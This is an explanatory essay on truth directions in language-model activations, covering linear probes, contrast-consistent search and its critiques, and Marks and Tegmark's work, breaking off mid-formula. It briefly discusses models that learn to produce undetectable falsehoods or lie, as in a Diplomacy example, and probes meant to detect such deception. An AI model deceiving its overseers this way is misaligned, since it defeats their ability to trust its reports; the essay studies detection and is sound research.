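# Truth directions in language models: do they encode beliefs, seemings or correlates of truth?

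## What a probe reads, and how appearing true differs from being believed

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which true statements tend to separate from false ones. To find one, researchers usually give a model many sentences they already know to be true or false, record the numbers it computes as it reads each sentence, and search those numbers for a pattern that tracks the sentences' truth. They have found such patterns in a range of models since the early 2020s, but they disagree about what the patterns encode. A truth direction could encode what the model believes, or it could encode how true a statement appears to the model, much as a claim can look true to a person who knows better. It could also encode some other property that happens to correlate with truth in the sentences the researchers chose.

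What a truth direction encodes matters partly for practical reasons. The usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts, don't work on a system that cannot receive money. But researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model, partly to detect deception. If a lie detector compares a model's answers with a truth direction that encodes only how things appear, it will give a false alarm whenever the model correctly rejects a falsehood that appears true.

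### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for each possible next token. To do this, it assigns each input token an initial list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the lists through many layers in turn. Each layer changes the lists in two steps.

In the first step, attention, the model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example prompt, "New Orleans is in", the list for "Orleans" takes in information from "New", so it can then represent the city rather than a place in France. The list for "in" takes in information from all the words before it. In the second step, a small neural network recombines the numbers in each token's list separately. The next layer repeats both steps with its own learned settings.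 Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from earlier layers to later ones. After the final layer, the model computes its prediction from the last token's list alone, and a good model will give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

The list of numbers at a given layer and word position is called an activation, or hidden state. One of the models that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a sentence of eight tokens produces 256 activations, or about a million numbers. Anyone looking for a truth direction has to choose which of these activations to examine.

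The choice of word position is fairly standard. Poulis and colleagues take the activation at the final token, which in their datasets is always a full stop. Attention passes information only forwards, so this is the only position where the model can have combined information from the whole sentence, even though a full stop has no content of its own. The choice of layer is less settled. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracy in the middle layers for every model and dataset. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer at which truth becomes readable depends on the kind of statement. For simple facts about cities it is an early to middle layer, while for sums it is much deeper.

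### Directions and probes

The numbers in an activation can serve as the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Nobody can picture a space with 4,096 coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction is an arrow in that space. Multiplying each coordinate of the point by the matching coordinate of the arrow and adding the products gives the point's projection onto the direction, which is how far the point lies along the arrow.

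Suppose, then, that activations had only two numbers, and that the model's activation at the end of "The city of Paris is in France." is (2, 1). Let the candidate truth direction be (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length 1. The projection is

0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that reads a property off the model's activations. A linear probe converts a projection like this one into a probability, usually with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps large positive numbers close to 1, large negative numbers close to 0, and zero to 0.5. Here σ(2.2) is about 0.90, so the probe gives the sentence a 90% probability of being true. If "The city of Paris is in Australia." were at (−1, −2), its projection would be −2.0 and the output about 0.12.

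The toy case also shows how much information a linear probe discards. The point (1.4, 1.8) lies elsewhere on the page, but its projection is also 2.2 and its output is also 0.90. Differences at right angles to the arrow don't affect the output, so the arrow the researcher ends up with determines which differences the probe can detect.

Researchers usually learn a truth direction from labelled examples. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation of their training set, which centres the data on zero. They then use logistic regression to adjust a list of weights until true statements get outputs near 1 and false ones get outputs near 0. They define the truth direction at that layer as the fitted list of weights. A mass-mean probe is simpler. It averages the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones, and takes the direction from the false average to the true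 average. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, the mass-mean probe was reasonably accurate, but logistic regression did better than both it and a more flexible, non-linear probe.

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on two image-recognition networks, using the activations to predict the class of a picture. Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to the truth of statements in 2023.

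A probe of this kind reads only the activation, not the sentence, and attaching it doesn't change how the model runs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to scanning someone's brain while the person considers a claim, and inferring from the scan alone whether the person believes it. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows why the inference is uncertain. A scan that sorted true claims from false ones might be detecting belief, but it might equally be detecting that a claim looks right to the person, which is a different state.

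### Looking true and being believed

People usually believe what looks true to them, so appearing true is easy to confuse with being believed. In an illusion, though, something can look true to a person who doesn't believe it. The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal.

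Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, use "seeming" for a state in which a proposition appears true to a subject, whether or not the subject believes it. They disagree about what seemings are, and some identify them with beliefs or with inclinations to believe. McAllister, in *Seemings as Sui Generis*, treats the Müller-Lyer illusion as the standard objection to identifying seemings with beliefs, since the two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal.

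Seemings need not involve the senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* distinguishes perceptual, memory, introspective and intellectual seemings. An intellectual seeming arises from considering a proposition. This is the kind relevant to truth directions, because a language model processing a sentence has nothing to look at. The best-known example is the naive comprehension axiom in set theory, which says that every condition determines a set containing exactly the things that meet it. Being a teacup determines the set of teacups, and even an impossible condition determines the empty set. It is hard to see how the axiom could be false.

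In or around 1901, Bertrand Russell discovered how this goes wrong. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* starts by assuming that the condition of not being a member of itself determines a set. If that set is a member of itself, it fails the condition, so it is not a member of itself. If it is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member of itself.

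In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer (1998) reports knowing all this and not believing the axiom, yet finding that it still seems true. This feature is called persistence, meaning that a state survives after its subject has accepted that what it presents is false. Bealer also describes having the belief without the seeming. Bealer believes some theorems, having seen the proofs, although they seem neither true nor false. Bealer likewise learned that 25² = 625 from a calculation or a table, and no amount of contemplation makes it seem true in the way that "if P, then not not-P" does.

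To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case. We ordinarily expect beliefs to respond to evidence, so they tend to form when evidence supports them and to go when it turns against them. We also expect them to combine with other beliefs in inference and to guide action, in that someone who believes a claim is disposed to act as if it were true. For example, the person who measured the Müller-Lyer lines immediately came to believe that they were equal. Knowing that one line is ten centimetres long, the person can infer that the other is too, and if asked to cut a piece of string to match each line, will cut two equal pieces. The lines still look unequal, but the person doesn't rely on that appearance when reasoning or acting.

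Meeting these expectations takes more than having the information somewhere in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a representational view on which a stored representation counts as a belief only if the subject can use it in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what it wants. The expectations have exceptions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points to religious and political convictions and to clinical delusions, some of which seem resistant to evidence. Philosophers dispute whether these are unusual beliefs or some other state.

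Beliefs are also open to criticism in a way that seemings are not. McAllister imagines a passer-by at a roulette table to whom it seems, for no reason, that the ball will land on red. The passer-by is not at fault for having this seeming, but would be at fault for forming the belief on the same basis, because beliefs should rest on evidence and the evidence gives red a probability of one half. Beliefs are also easier to shift by illegitimate means. Bealer observes that authority, cajoling or intimidation easily raise at least some doubt about almost any belief, but seldom affect an intuition much.

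### Three readings of a truth direction

A truth direction might encode what the model believes (the belief reading), what appears true to the model (the seeming reading), or only a feature that tends to accompany truth (the correlate reading).

Herrmann and Levinstein make the belief reading concrete. They describe an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, then uses the tag, along with whatever else it has computed, to determine its output. They argue that finding such a mechanism would make it reasonable to credit the model with beliefs, but they leave open whether any model has one. On the seeming reading, the model also registers the sentence as true, but later processing can overrule that registration without erasing it, just as one line can still look longer than another after a ruler shows that they are equal. On the correlate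 reading, the model need not register truth at all, and the probe may pick up a property that correlates with it. Herrmann and Levinstein's candidates include being easy to verify online and being accepted by the scientific community.

We can't tell which reading is correct from a probe's high score, because all of them predict one. Researchers need claims whose truth is settled and unambiguous to train and test a probe, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth on such claims. "Paris is in France" is true, and a capable model presumably believes it. It also looks true, and a lot of text on the internet agrees with it. A probe could get every sentence of this sort right by tracking any of these properties.

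A probe can score almost perfectly using a direction that does not encode truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, these probes separated true from false almost without error. The researchers then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." They measured the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For probes from layers 4 to 10, the figure was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. The early direction may register something like whether the city and the country belong together, which goes with truth only when the statement isn't negated. Scores on the simple statements did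 not reveal this problem, because they were about as high at layer 4 as in the layers where the probe also worked on negated statements.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) collects three more general reasons why a probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. A flexible enough probe can learn the task itself, which is one argument for using linear probes. Probes can also reach high accuracy on some tasks when the network's weights are random and untrained. Finally, a model may not use the information that a probe can extract from it. This last reason matters for the belief reading because a state that never influences inference or output lacks most of what people ordinarily expect of a belief. Evidence that the model uses the information would support the belief reading but would not be decisive, because appearances also influence what people do, and a model could base its answers on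 how widely accepted a claim is.

Garg's own remedy is to compare each score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input would give without using the model. This is a sensible check for the crudest correlates, such as words that appear mostly in the true sentences. It does not separate belief from seeming, because a direction that encoded either could easily score above the floor.

The readings make different predictions only where belief, appearance and the usual correlates of truth differ. Suppose a model correctly answers that the naive comprehension axiom is false, and can derive Russell's paradox when asked. If the truth direction encodes belief, the axiom's activation should fall on the false side. If it encodes a seeming, and the axiom still seems true to the model, as it does to Bealer, the activation should stay on the true side. If it encodes a correlate of truth,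 the prediction depends on which one. Expert acceptance would put the axiom on the false side, while resemblance to the opening sentence of a textbook chapter might well put it on the true side.

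## Contrast-consistent search: finding a truth direction without labels

The probes described so far learn from statements labelled true or false. A probe trained this way may pick up what the labellers would say, which is only a correlate of truth, and nobody can train one on questions whose answers are unknown. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels. They wanted to recover the knowledge represented inside a model, as distinct from what it outputs.

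What a model says can differ from what it takes to be true because of how developers train it. A model that imitates human text will learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a model that people reward for answers they like may learn to produce falsehoods that those people can't detect. Either model might still compute whether a statement is true, since that is useful for many tasks. Burns and colleagues imagine an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players have reasons to lie to each other. The agent's messages would be poor evidence of what it takes to be true, but its activations might be better.

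Researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains it with a distinction from Christiano and colleagues (2021). A "direct translator" reports what the model represents internally, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Both give the same answers on questions the judge gets right, so the judge's labels on those questions don't distinguish them.

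Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses a rule of logic instead of labels to find a truth direction. The answer to a clear-cut yes-no question can't be both "yes" and "no", so if one answer has probability p, the other has probability 1 − p. CCS looks for a direction that obeys this rule, because Burns and colleagues expected few features inside a language model other than truth to obey it.

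### The procedure

The researcher starts with a list of questions and turns each one into a contrast pair by writing it out with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." Exactly one member of each pair is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher then runs the model on each text separately and records its activation at the last token.

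The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". This difference must be removed, because a direction that merely detected the word "Yes" would satisfy the negation rule perfectly. The researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts with their own average. Suppose that on one coordinate the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average 1. A pair at 5.7 and 0.4 becomes 0.7 and −0.6. The subtraction removes the average gap of 4 and keeps what is particular to this pair.

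Subtracting averages can also remove information about truth. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question in the training set, every "Yes" text would be true and every "No" text false, so the subtraction would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. Burns and colleagues used datasets with equal numbers of each answer. Angsten and Hays (2023) showed in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that an unequal mix can stop the method from working, which raises the question of whether it really avoids the need for labels.

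CCS then applies a linear probe to each normalized activation, adding a constant to the projection before the sigmoid function. Call the output for the "Yes" text p⁺ and the output for the "No" text p⁻. The search begins with a random direction and adjusts it to reduce a loss, which is the sum of two terms averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

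The consistency loss is zero when the outputs add up to 1. A useless probe that gave 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so the confidence loss penalizes such a probe. The consistency loss is still needed to penalize a probe that gave 0 to everything, because its confidence loss would be zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
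| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows show why the probe's outputs don't measure degrees of confidence. Someone can coherently think a claim is 60% likely to be true and 40% likely to be false, but a probe that gave those probabilities would incur 1,600 times the loss of one that gave 0.99 and 0.01. The search therefore favours extreme outputs however weak the model's evidence may be.

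*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of this in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the answer. On one dataset, CCS gave far more extreme outputs for the encoder's activations than for the decoder's, but it was right only 52% of the time on the encoder, compared with 98% on the decoder.

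To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ with 1 − p⁻ and counts anything above 0.5 as "yes". Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give 0.85. As Fry and colleagues point out, the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.7 would therefore also produce a "yes", even though the probe scores both texts as probably true. So CCS ranks two answers to the same question. It need not separate true statements from false ones in general, and a single output does not classify a statement as true or false.

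The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction is the true end. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 give the same loss as 0.99 and 0.01, so a probe that got every question wrong could have the same loss as one that got every question right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe a way to identify the true end without labels. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one of them must be false, so the statement joining them with "and" is false too. The probe should put that joint statement at the false end, provided that the model can evaluate conjunctions.

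### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topic classification, inference between sentences, story completion, general question answering and common sense. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with about nine prompt wordings. They compared CCS with the model's own answers, taken from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies. To correct for models that favour one reply regardless of the question, they moved the threshold until each reply was chosen half the time. They also trained a probe with labels as a ceiling. The averages exclude the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

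| Model | Model's own answers (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS did better than the models' own answers, which is impressive for a method that uses neither labels nor those answers. But T5 alone accounts for more than half of the average gain, and RoBERTa's own answers were better than those from CCS. The labelled probe was 12.5 points ahead of CCS on average, so the activations held a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS missed.

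Further results suggest that CCS was not just copying the model's outputs. In T5 and UnifiedQA, it worked better on activations from the middle of the network than on those next to the output. It also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is evidence against the probe tracking only the narrowest correlates of truth, such as which reply is usually right in a particular dataset, but a broad correlate, such as how well an answer fits the text before it, could transfer just as well.

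In the experiment closest to the paper's aim, Burns and colleagues tried to make models say false things by putting absurd answers before each question, including that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that a model would imitate these errors while still representing the truth internally. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the stated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

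This result supports the belief reading, on which the model still believes the right answer while saying something else, but less strongly than it seems to. UnifiedQA was the only model whose answers got clearly worse, and GPT-J's improved. A prefix of correct answers had similar effects, so the misleading prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual rather than because its answers were false. The 83.8% also comes from the encoder. In the decoder, which is closer to the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, following the model's stated accuracy most of the way down.

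The encoder result shows that a model can retain information about the right answer even when its answers have got worse. The seeming reading also allows for this, although here later processing would have overridden a correct appearance. The correlate reading allows for it too, if the prefix didn't change the correlate.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, set up a more controlled version by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored the probes on a scale from 0%, for a probe that follows Bob's wrong answers, to 100%, for one that follows the truth. CCS scored 54%, against 75% for a labelled probe that also used contrast pairs, so it can evidently find a direction that tracks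 the truth even when the model's output is wrong. But it scored only 15% when they trained it on a mixture of all the examples, with and without Bob, which is closer to its intended use.

### How much the contrast pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They ran principal component analysis on the differences between the two normalized activations in each pair and used the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, as the truth direction. Its accuracy averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS.

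Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argued from this comparison that nearly all of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and very little from the new loss. Using slightly lower figures from the CCS paper, Emmons calculated that the principal component was 97% as accurate as CCS and another standard technique 98%. These percentages slightly overstate how well the alternatives did, since guessing would already score 50%. Counting only the accuracy above guessing, the principal component still achieved about 95% of what CCS did.

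The similarity has a mathematical explanation, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose. Let X be the position of a "Yes" text along some direction and Y the position of the matching "No" text. Normalization has already made both average zero, so the spread of the differences is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large and positive when the two members lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. A pair at 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while a pair at 1 and 1 contributes nothing. So the principal component is not really an alternative to negation consistency. Taking differences within contrast pairs already builds it in.

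Fry and colleagues found that directions chosen at random averaged 64% accuracy across five datasets, compared with 71% for CCS and 73% for the first principal component. Some of the random directions' success probably comes from using labels to decide which end is true, since a direction that is wrong 60% of the time becomes right 60% of the time when reversed. Still, random directions achieved about two-thirds of CCS's improvement over guessing, which makes its 71% much less striking than it first appears.

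The confidence part of the loss matters more than the consistency part. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B. With only the confidence loss, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency loss, it fell to between 60% and 70%. This fits poorly with the original motivation for CCS, which was that consistency distinguishes truth from other features.

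Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, every output is close to 0.5, so every pair adds up to about 1 even if the direction means nothing. The confidence loss steers the search towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. In a well-made set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of these directions. When some other difference between the members of a pair is larger, CCS may find that instead. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy its loss.

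In the COPA dataset, for example, each item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, so the members of a contrast pair endorse different options. Schouten and Bloem found that the most contrastive direction in Llama-2-7B tracked whether the endorsed option was pleasant or unpleasant, with guests going hungry towards one end and guests being gracious towards the other. The second most contrastive direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The negation rule doesn't favour truth over pleasantness here, because only one of the two options can be the nicer one.

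### Later versions and current use

Most later versions of CCS try to make it more stable or less likely to pick up features other than truth. Because the search starts from a random direction, repeated runs can give different results. On one dataset of sentence pairs, Schouten and Bloem ran it 30 times and got accuracies from 49% to 90%. They therefore rewrote the problem so that standard linear algebra solves it directly, with no random start. Their solution is about as accurate as CCS where CCS is reliable, and falls between its best and worst runs elsewhere. It also ranks all the contrastive directions, which is how they found the two in COPA. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used an earlier variant, contrast-consistent reflection, which looks for a flat boundary across which the two members of each pair are mirror images. It converges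 more reliably than CCS and otherwise behaves much like it.

Cluster normalization deals with distracting features, which CCS can find instead of truth. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) added one random word to half of a set of film-review prompts and a different word to the other half. The added word can affect the difference between the two members of a pair even though both contain it. Suppose that the gap between "positive" and "negative" texts on some coordinate is 5 when the added word is "banana" and 3 when it is "shed". Subtracting the overall averages removes a gap of 4 from every pair, which leaves +1 for the banana pairs and −1 for the shed pairs. CCS can then achieve a low loss by separating the pairs according to their added word.

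To fix this, Laurito and colleagues group similar pairs and normalize each group separately. They base the groups on the average of each pair's two activations, where the difference between true and false should largely cancel, so that the grouping doesn't remove truth as well. On the random-word prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of the principal-component method from 51% to 81%. It made almost no difference when they varied the instructions, for instance by presenting the answers as those of a careful professor. They say the method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it attributes to a character it is simulating.

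By 2026, researchers used CCS as a standard baseline and no longer treated it as a reliable way to find out what a model believes. An early commentary, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, had already argued that people were too enthusiastic about the original results. Some researchers still use the method to look for beliefs. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) apply it to matched harmful and safe statements, and measure whether a model's scores reverse properly when one statement negates the other. They call the scores beliefs, but note that the scores aren't probabilities in the usual sense.

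Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) also rely on consistency, but they use the model's output probabilities instead of a probe on its activations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they search for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The method has a similar weakness because it can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When they arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing.

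Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried CCS and several rival methods on data less tidy than the usual benchmarks and found none of them reliable. When a prompt about a maths problem mentioned a professor's opinion, which was right only half the time, most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points, and cluster normalization hardly helped. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, CCS's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

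Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A probe that tracked confidence should have given the opinions middling scores. No method that worked without labels for the task gave much more confident scores to the maths than to the opinions, and CCS mostly separated one kind of text from the other. The researchers could detect all these failures because they had the correct labels. People would most want to use CCS where there are no labels, and a failure there could easily go unnoticed.

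## The geometry of truth and how general truth directions are

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled statements and chose them carefully to try to exclude features other than truth. They wanted to know whether a language model has a single representation of truth that covers different subjects and sentence structures. Earlier probes had failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that a model might lack one. Marks and Tegmark studied three versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

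### True and false statements from simple templates

Each of the main datasets follows a template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" in the city dataset. Others give the English meaning of a Spanish word, or say that one number is larger or smaller than another. Marks and Tegmark also inserted "not" into the city and Spanish statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They used "true" to mean factually correct, so if a model names the wrong country because someone asked it to, its statement is still false.

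They built the datasets to remove some obvious shortcuts. If most sentences ending in "China" were true, a probe could learn to detect the word "China", so they made each country about as common in the false statements as in the true ones. When they joined two city statements with "and", they made each half true independently with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that the combined statement is true half the time.

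Garg later tested how well the wording alone predicts whether a statement is true, by training classifiers on short fragments of the text. The classifiers did no better than guessing on the city statements, but they were right 97% to 99% of the time on the two number datasets, because the words for the two numbers determine which is larger. So we learn very little about the model from a probe that does well on the number dataset it was trained on. Transfer to a dataset with different wording is much better evidence.

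### Where the signal appears

Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to examine by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They gave the model two statements correctly labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. They reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one layer and word position with its Toronto counterpart. If the replacement made the model more likely to answer TRUE, that activation must have affected its answer.

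In the 13-billion-parameter model, the activations that mattered fell into three groups. The first was over the name of the city, and probably represents which city it is. The second was at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and converting these activations directly into words gives "true" or "TRUE". The third was between these two, over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth there because the model has processed the whole statement by that point but not yet the request for a label. This position doesn't suit every case, since the 70-billion-parameter model gathers information over the full stop for city statements but not for Spanish ones.

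They then recorded the activations over the full stop without any prompt about TRUE or FALSE, and plotted them with principal component analysis. The analysis doesn't use labels, but in the two larger models the true and false statements of each main dataset formed visibly separate groups along the first two components. Truth was therefore one of the largest differences between the activations, partly because the templates hold most other things constant.

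The direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so the true end for one was the false end for the other. In the largest model they shared a direction, and in the smallest they clustered by surface features such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. City statements and their negations showed a similar change across the layers of a single model, separating in opposite directions in the early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and in the same direction after that.

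Marks and Tegmark suggest that this pattern could arise because the model represents both truth and how closely a city and country are associated. A close association is a sign of truth in statements without "not" and of falsehood in statements with it. The directions separating true from false statements in the datasets are therefore opposite if association varies more than truth, the same if truth varies more, and close to right angles if the two vary about equally. On this account, a model computes association first and something more abstract later.

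### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when the model represents truth very simply. This happens when a feature unrelated to truth varies along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, and that direction tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature.

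Suppose activations had two numbers, with the average false statement at (−1, 0) and the average true statement at (1, 0). Truth then varies along the direction (1, 0). Suppose another feature moves statements along the diagonal (1, 1), and has moved one false statement from (−1, 0) to (2, 3). The dot product of this statement with (1, 0) is 2, which wrongly puts it on the true side. Its dot product with (5, −4) is 10 − 12 = −2, which correctly puts it on the false side. The direction (5, −4) classifies better, even though it isn't the direction along which truth varies, because a step of (1, 1) changes the dot product by only 5 − 4 = 1, while the average true and false statements differ by 10.

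If μ⁻ is the average false activation and μ⁺ the average true one, the mass-mean direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0)

Because the diagonal feature is equally common among true and false statements, it averages out, and θ points along the truth direction. To classify new statements from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark correct for the interference by using Σ⁻¹θ in place of θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies within the two groups and how much the coordinates vary together. If Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), then Σ⁻¹θ is (10/9, −8/9), which points along (5, −4). They prove that logistic regression gives the same corrected direction when there is unlimited data and both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. In that case both methods classify statements the same way, but Marks and Tegmark's method represents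 truth by θ, while logistic regression represents it by Σ⁻¹θ.

The averaging removes only features that are equally common in the true and false statements. If the true statements are also more familiar, the mass-mean direction will include familiarity. The method therefore improves on logistic regression when the other features are unrelated to truth, but it does not remove features that correlate with truth in the training data.

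### Transfer between datasets, and the control for plausible text

Training on varied statements offers some protection against picking up correlates of truth. The association between city and country pushes the mass-mean direction in opposite ways in the city dataset and the negated dataset, so training on both should cancel much of its effect. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better when trained on both statements and their opposites, and that transfer was generally better in the larger models.

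The most impressive transfer is from numbers to Spanish, two unrelated subjects. Mass-mean probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations in both of the larger models, while Garg's text-only classifier got 49%. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were right on 96% and 99% of the negated Spanish statements, compared with 50% for the text-only classifier.

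Probes trained on only one kind of statement did much worse. Probes trained on plain city statements and tested on negated ones were 75% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 37% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter one, so a larger model did not always help. When probes were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, accuracy was 7% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. Garg's text-only classifier scored 0% on the same test, because the number words that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false. The smaller model's probe scored almost as low, so it may have learned little more than whether the larger number came first.

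Marks and Tegmark also considered whether the direction encodes truth or only how plausible the text is, since true sentences are often more predictable than false ones. The correlation between truth and the log probability that the largest model assigns to a sentence is 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For negated statements the correlation is negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the most likely sentence is false. A probe that detected only plausibility would therefore get most negated statements wrong.

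As a direct control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text with no factual claims to judge. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and the probes learned to tell these endings apart. They did well on the plain Spanish statements but fell below chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. This is strong evidence against the simplest correlate reading, that a truth direction tracks only how likely the text is. Other correlates remain possible, since Marks and Tegmark used only simple and uncontroversial statements and say they cannot separate truth from features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

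### Changing the model's answers

To test whether a model uses a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and checked whether the model changed its label. They used plain Spanish translations, which none of the probes had been trained on.

They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement would raise the probe's score to that of the average true statement. In the two-number example above, this rule scales the arrow (5, −4) to (1.22, −0.98). Adding it moves the average false statement to (0.22, −0.98), while the average true statement is at (1, 0). So adding a tilted arrow can produce the probe score of a true statement without producing anything like a true statement's activation.

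The score is the normalized indirect effect. For each statement, take the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE. Call the average of this difference PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false statements, and PD* for false statements after the intervention. The effect is

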